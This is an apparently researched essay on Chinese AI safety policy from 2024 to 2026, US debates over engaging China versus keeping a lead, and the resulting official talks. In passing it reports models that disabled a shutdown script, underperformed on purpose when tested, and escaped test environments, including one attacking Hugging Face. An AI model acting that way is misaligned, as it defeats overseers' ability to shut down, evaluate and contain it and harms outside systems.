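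China's leaders began to speak more about the risks of AI in early 2025. In January, Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's top seven officials, told the Davos meeting that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a probable but neglected danger. In April the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Ministries learn the leadership's priorities from study sessions, but the sessions create no legal duties. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo, said in Shanghai three months later that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", but it is not known whether he said the same at the session.

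That autumn, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control in a new roadmap for technical standards. By contrast, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Not every official body shared the concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from late 2025 in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank was probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a member of CnAISDA. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that CAICT's published tests had narrowed. Its April 2024 benchmark covered models'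 "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but an update a year later gave results only for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

In 2026 the warnings came from China's top leaders. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that humanity could lose control of AI if governments were slow to regulate, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). On 17 July Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time. MIRI quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She is not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase, because Chinese officials have used "controllable" to mean political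 control, cybersecurity and reliance on domestic technology. The English summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) omits "loss of control" and says that AI must be "always under human control".

New binding rules had come into force two days before Xi spoke, but they dealt with AI companions. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports that platforms with more than 100,000 monthly users must also submit a security assessment.

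In September the internet regulator itself warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology. On the 14th TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a new version of its main guidance, written under the regulator's direction. The framework is much more specific than Xi's speech. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can predict or control. But it makes innovation the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI's supply chain.

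The framework is not law, but in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators could use it as a standard when they supervise companies. This gives developers a reason to follow it, especially as they already need the regulator's approval to offer services to the public.

In November the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Neither text binds developers. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says there is still no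 official draft.

The two main accounts of the July conference, both in the same report, differ on how far the warnings have changed practice. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a compliance matter and that regulators still care mostly about content. Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since 2025. Graylin signed the 2023 extinction statement, so he is unlikely to be playing down concern because he dismisses the risk. His account fits the binding rules better, while Triolo's fits the research and the speeches.

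### Did the outreach cause the change?

Singer and colleagues argue that policy entrepreneurs brought ideas about AI safety into Chinese policy. In their account, Chinese scientists pressed for a domestic safety institute after Bletchley, in a form that suited the party. The documents give this account some support. The one CnAISDA presented in Paris mentioned evaluation, research and standards, largely the same functions Britain had given its institute. It also called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, an idea that scientists at the Venice dialogue had endorsed five months earlier. The companies made their domestic commitments seven months after the Seoul summit.

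Zhou Bowen may have influenced the 2026 framework in a similar way, though this is unproven. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the 2025 dialogue and wrote its risk framework with Concordia. By March 2026 he was chairing TC260's new working group on AI safety, and at its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260 published Framework 3.0 less than six months later. But Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names only two of the bodies that helped to draft it, and neither is Zhou's laboratory.

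The government may have had a different motive from the scientists. Singer and colleagues think it backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, which would explain why the network had an English website and no testing role. That motive explains less well the Third Plenum and the Politburo session, where leaders were mainly addressing their own officials. It also fits poorly with 2026, when Xi's language on loss of control grew stronger just as China came to depend less on Western forums for a place in those discussions. By July China had its own World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding signatories and no major Western democracy among them. Xi may still have wanted to look like a responsible leader to the new members, though governments at the UN's AI dialogue that month prioritised building capacity over safety.

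Incidents explain some of the rest. The companion rules respond to harms officials could see in China, such as emotional dependence and risks to children. The best-known frontier AI incidents happened abroad. The framework's description of models breaking into outside systems resembles an incident in summer 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such reports could have alarmed Chinese officials even without the dialogues, but they cannot explain the policy changes of 2024 and early 2025, which came earlier.

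China's progress in AI is probably the strongest alternative explanation for the timing. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more concerned as those models approached the frontier. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the most capable Chinese models, just before Xi's speech. But progress can also make safety less of a priority. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the leadership put more effort into spreading AI through the economy, and the think tank still ranked loss of control fairly low at the end of that year.

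Progress in AI also doesn't explain why Chinese institutions chose these particular ideas. A government worried about powerful models could have responded with secrecy or tighter licensing instead of early-warning thresholds and a network modelled on foreign safety institutes. Outreach therefore explains the form and vocabulary of Chinese safety policy better than it explains why China's leaders decided to talk about loss of control.

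Drafting records would help most to establish what is driving China's AI safety policy, especially if they show officials adopting a specific proposal from the scientists before any incident or foreign government had made it familiar. Future policy will also help. If China mainly wants a seat in global forums, its promises are likely to be strongest in documents for foreigners and to fade when no summit is near. If incidents are driving policy, new rules are likely to follow them closely and cover much the same harms. If growing AI capability is the cause, the government is likely to require tests of the most advanced Chinese models even without foreign attention.

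Z.ai's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model in September 2026 has more than one possible explanation. The company's founder had signed the Venice statement and the red lines appeal, which suggests that outreach may have made a difference. But GLM-5.3 was a newer model, released in a year when cyber capabilities were rising quickly, and a developer that had never attended a dialogue might have been just as careful.

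## Engage China or treat it as a rival: the dispute, 2023–2026

Some people who feared a catastrophe from AI were meeting Chinese scientists, while others with the same fear urged the United States to keep Chinese developers well behind. The two camps share a funder, Dustin Moskovitz. His philanthropic money has supported the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation he backs, helped pay for a June 2026 report that treats Chinese models as a national security threat. Both camps want to avoid a reckless race but disagree about whether an American lead or an understanding with China is more likely to prevent one.

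### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the starkest case for treating China as a rival in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected advanced AI to bring decisive military power, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party would start competing in earnest once it understood this. He wanted a trillion-dollar American build-out of computing and energy, and argued that a healthy lead would leave time to make the systems safe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that he then launched a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

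The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying rivals the best chips. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could then share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a stronger military alliance.

The Biden administration had already imposed broad export controls in October 2022, limiting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could support the controls after years of warning about racing. He replied that the two positions were compatible. If the countries were evenly matched, he said, it would be rational for each to keep pushing the technology forward, and nothing would stop them.

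Anthropic developed this argument in a May 2026 policy paper with two scenarios for 2028. Democracies have a commanding lead in one, while in the other China is close to the frontier because the US government failed to build on its advantage or loosened the controls. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei listed chip controls among the policies that "preserve optionality" until governments are ready to do more. He also called for tighter controls and a coalition of democracies with shared supply chains, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

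Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from policies that hold them back. Fudan University published a critique of Amodei's June essay that examines these interests. Companies on the other side have commercial interests too, including Nvidia, which makes the chips and calls the controls misguided. In December 2025 President Trump said he would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported that Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

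In *Red Lines* (June 2026), Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objects to the "AI race" framing because it measures only how far China is behind. He argues that a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. He reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Most of his recommendations are meant to gather information, such as publishing a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. An advocate of engagement could accept many of them.

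### The case for engagement

Max Tegmark, the physicist who had raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute in Beijing, replied to Amodei in October 2024 with the essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knew how to control AI that was smarter than people, so the country that built it first would lose along with everyone else. He called this a suicide race rather than an arms race, which somebody can win. He wanted each government to impose binding safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest, and to favour AI tools that people can control.

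Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, disputes that the United States and China are in a race. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that the companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, are American and are racing each other. They said that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, that the government was promoting the use of AI across the economy, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. An article in Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and that the government has not centralised computing power, which a state-led attempt would probably need. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support.

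The evidence shows that China's government has focused on applications rather than AGI, but it is less clear from this evidence what China would do with more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the focus on applications suits China's strengths, and Transformer notes that relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for laboratories short of advanced chips. If the shortage is part of the reason China isn't racing, supporters of export controls can cite the same evidence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI.

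MIRI's memo on China uses quotations to argue that China wants to coordinate, which American officials doubt. The April 2026 version began with Ding Xuexiang's Davos speech. By July MIRI had put Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech first, and in October it added the warnings from China's new safety framework. The memo does not name its intended readers, but its language, English, and its argument suggest that outreach to Chinese scientists also has an audience in Washington. A Chinese statement may weaken the American argument that restraint is pointless because China will never slow down, even if the statement changes nothing in Beijing.

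The July version of MIRI's memo said Xi had warned that AI "could escape human control". The October version drops that interpretation and only quotes him, which is wise because specialists disagree about what he meant.

### An illustrative game

A small example with invented numbers helps show what the two camps disagree about. Suppose the United States and China each choose between caution and racing. The table gives the payoffs for the United States, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

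| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is cautious** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that China is cautious. Caution is then worth 4*p* on average to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. Both countries would be best off if both were cautious, but a country that thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to be cautious should race.

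Dialogue can help here. If meetings raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.7, caution becomes the better choice, by 2.8 to 2.7.

If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner expects to dominate the world, then racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* even if China is certain to be cautious. Reassurance can't make caution the better choice unless the payoffs also change, for example through a penalty that makes racing alone worth 3 again, or evidence that the winner would lose control of its own system. Tegmark in effect says that the winner would not get the 5. If he is right, the scientists' most useful work is to persuade both governments of the danger, and building trust comes second.

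Verification can also change the payoffs. In the first version of the game, the cautious country gets 0 if the other races, because it finds out too late. If inspections let it catch a cheat early and resume work, it might get 1.5 instead. Caution would then be the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/3.

The best case for a lead uses the same numbers. A country far enough ahead might be safe even if it slowed down while its rival raced. If being cautious alone is worth 2.5 to the leader, caution is its better choice whatever the rival does. But the lead has to be large, and Remler notes that in February 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5 scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. A lead also doesn't make the country behind more cautious, and it helps only if the leader spends the extra time on safety.

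### Whether to believe Chinese promises

Sceptics say that Chinese statements about AI risk are cheap talk, and the game partly supports them. Even in the first version, a country that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if the other is cautious, so it has a reason to promise caution whatever it plans to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Promises are more informative when they require a sacrifice, for example when a government delays one of its own companies' models or lets outsiders check a claim.

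China may also have other motives for the talks. Wong, in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describes Chinese AI diplomacy as a bid to set global standards and win influence in developing countries. She criticises the two Chinese experts on Senator Sanders's April 2026 panel for promoting their country's record. China also wants chips, which gives it a reason to sound worried about safety if it thinks Washington might relax export controls in return. Chinese policymaking is too closed for outsiders to rule these motives out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules.

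However, a government can want influence and also fear losing control of AI. Much of the evidence of Chinese concern, including the *Qiushi* essay, comes from documents written for officials at home, which would be a poor way to persuade Americans to supply chips. The sceptics' argument is a good reason not to make concessions in return for statements, but a weaker reason to avoid talks, which require little and may reveal something. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

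Another worry is that, because *anquan* also covers political control, a joint safety standard could give international approval to censorship. Remler notes that the 2025 version of China's safety framework listed "challenges to existing social order" as a risk. This is a strong objection to any broad agreement on "safe AI", but it has little force against an agreement on a specific danger, since a test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent measures the same thing in both countries.

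### What rivals can safely share

Cooperation could also help China build better AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, took this objection seriously and sorted safety research by risk. Their group included Yoshua Bengio and two members of the Safe AI Forum, so it was not hostile to cooperation. They considered four dangers: joint work might advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

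They judged two areas less risky. The first is research on verification, because a method for confirming how much computing power a developer used is unlikely to make anyone's model more capable. It still carries some risk, since inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. The paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. The second area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which mostly record what both sides already know.

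Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A computing cluster built for safety research can also be used to train dangerous models. Evaluators often use special techniques to get a model's best possible performance, and a rival could use them to improve its own systems. A test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may reveal what the tester knows about weak points in its own country's networks.

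The findings matter because model testing is a popular topic for official talks. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan leans towards discussing best practices for testing models for cross-border threats. By the standards of Bucknall and colleagues, the two governments could fairly safely compare when they test, what they test for and what result should delay a release, but they should be much more careful about sharing the tests themselves.

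This kind of selective sharing has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

### Whether race talk speeds up the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that China does not appear to be racing but may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. In the game's terms, hawkish framing leads China to think the United States is less likely to be cautious.

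There is little evidence that this has happened in China. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released an AI plan whose first line refers to a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it suggests that American rhetoric also reaches an audience in China. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua, makes a similar complaint about the language of "winning the AI race" in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*.

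The effect in the United States is much better documented. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Vice President Vance warned, in remarks quoted by Lawfare, that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

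Amodei is not responsible for these arguments, and he has supported transparency laws that many in the industry oppose. But the most serious weakness in his case for a lead is its assumption that the leader will use the extra time to be careful, when some of the people in power treat the race as a reason not to be. The engagement camp has a comparable problem, because it has yet to find a binding Chinese limit on frontier AI to show Washington as proof of restraint.

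Advocates of an American lead also accept that a lead alone would not be enough to make every developer pause. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. That would require talks with China at some point. The remaining disagreement is about when to begin them and how strong the American position should be by then.

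### Narrow talks, with the controls kept

A middle position is to talk about a few shared dangers now and keep the export controls. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests starting with the screening of synthetic DNA or with safeguards on models. The controls would not be negotiable in these talks, because delivered chips are hard to take back, while China could drop a safety promise at any time. Trading chips for promises would also make the promises weaker evidence that China is worried, since it would have a reason to make them either way.

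The controls do hinder engagement. The United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, a co-host of the scientists' 2024 dialogue, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite American experts who think the controls have made cooperation on governance harder. The value of the controls depends partly on how soon superintelligence arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that looser controls may make sense if it is not close, because the controls also reduce American companies' sales and influence. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will value even a short delay to China's progress.

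### The official talks

The first official US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the two sides wanted to discuss different things. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The governments had planned further rounds, but none took place before President Biden left office. A more concrete result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

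Talks resumed under Trump. After the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026, the two governments announced they would start a new dialogue. The United States chose Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead its side. He had recently responded to the Sanders panel by writing that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

The first session took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Including the dialogue in the trade talks gave it senior attention and a regular schedule. It also put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, which makes it easier to propose the bargain that the middle position rules out.

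Xi visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua wrote of "artificial intelligence". Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

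On 10 November Bessent was more specific, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. This is some evidence for the middle position, but one meeting cannot show whether the new restrictions made China less willing to make substantial concessions.

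Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The military commitment is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons but vaguer, because a human can be "involved" by approving a machine's recommendation in seconds. Bessent described no way to verify the commitment. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

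In two and a half years, the governments have moved from exchanging complaints to promising an alert system and saying they plan to compare testing practices. They have not announced any limit on what developers in either country may build. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support creates only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through. China's safety network, CnAISDA, started with no staff or budget of its own, so it is unclear which Chinese body would do this work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
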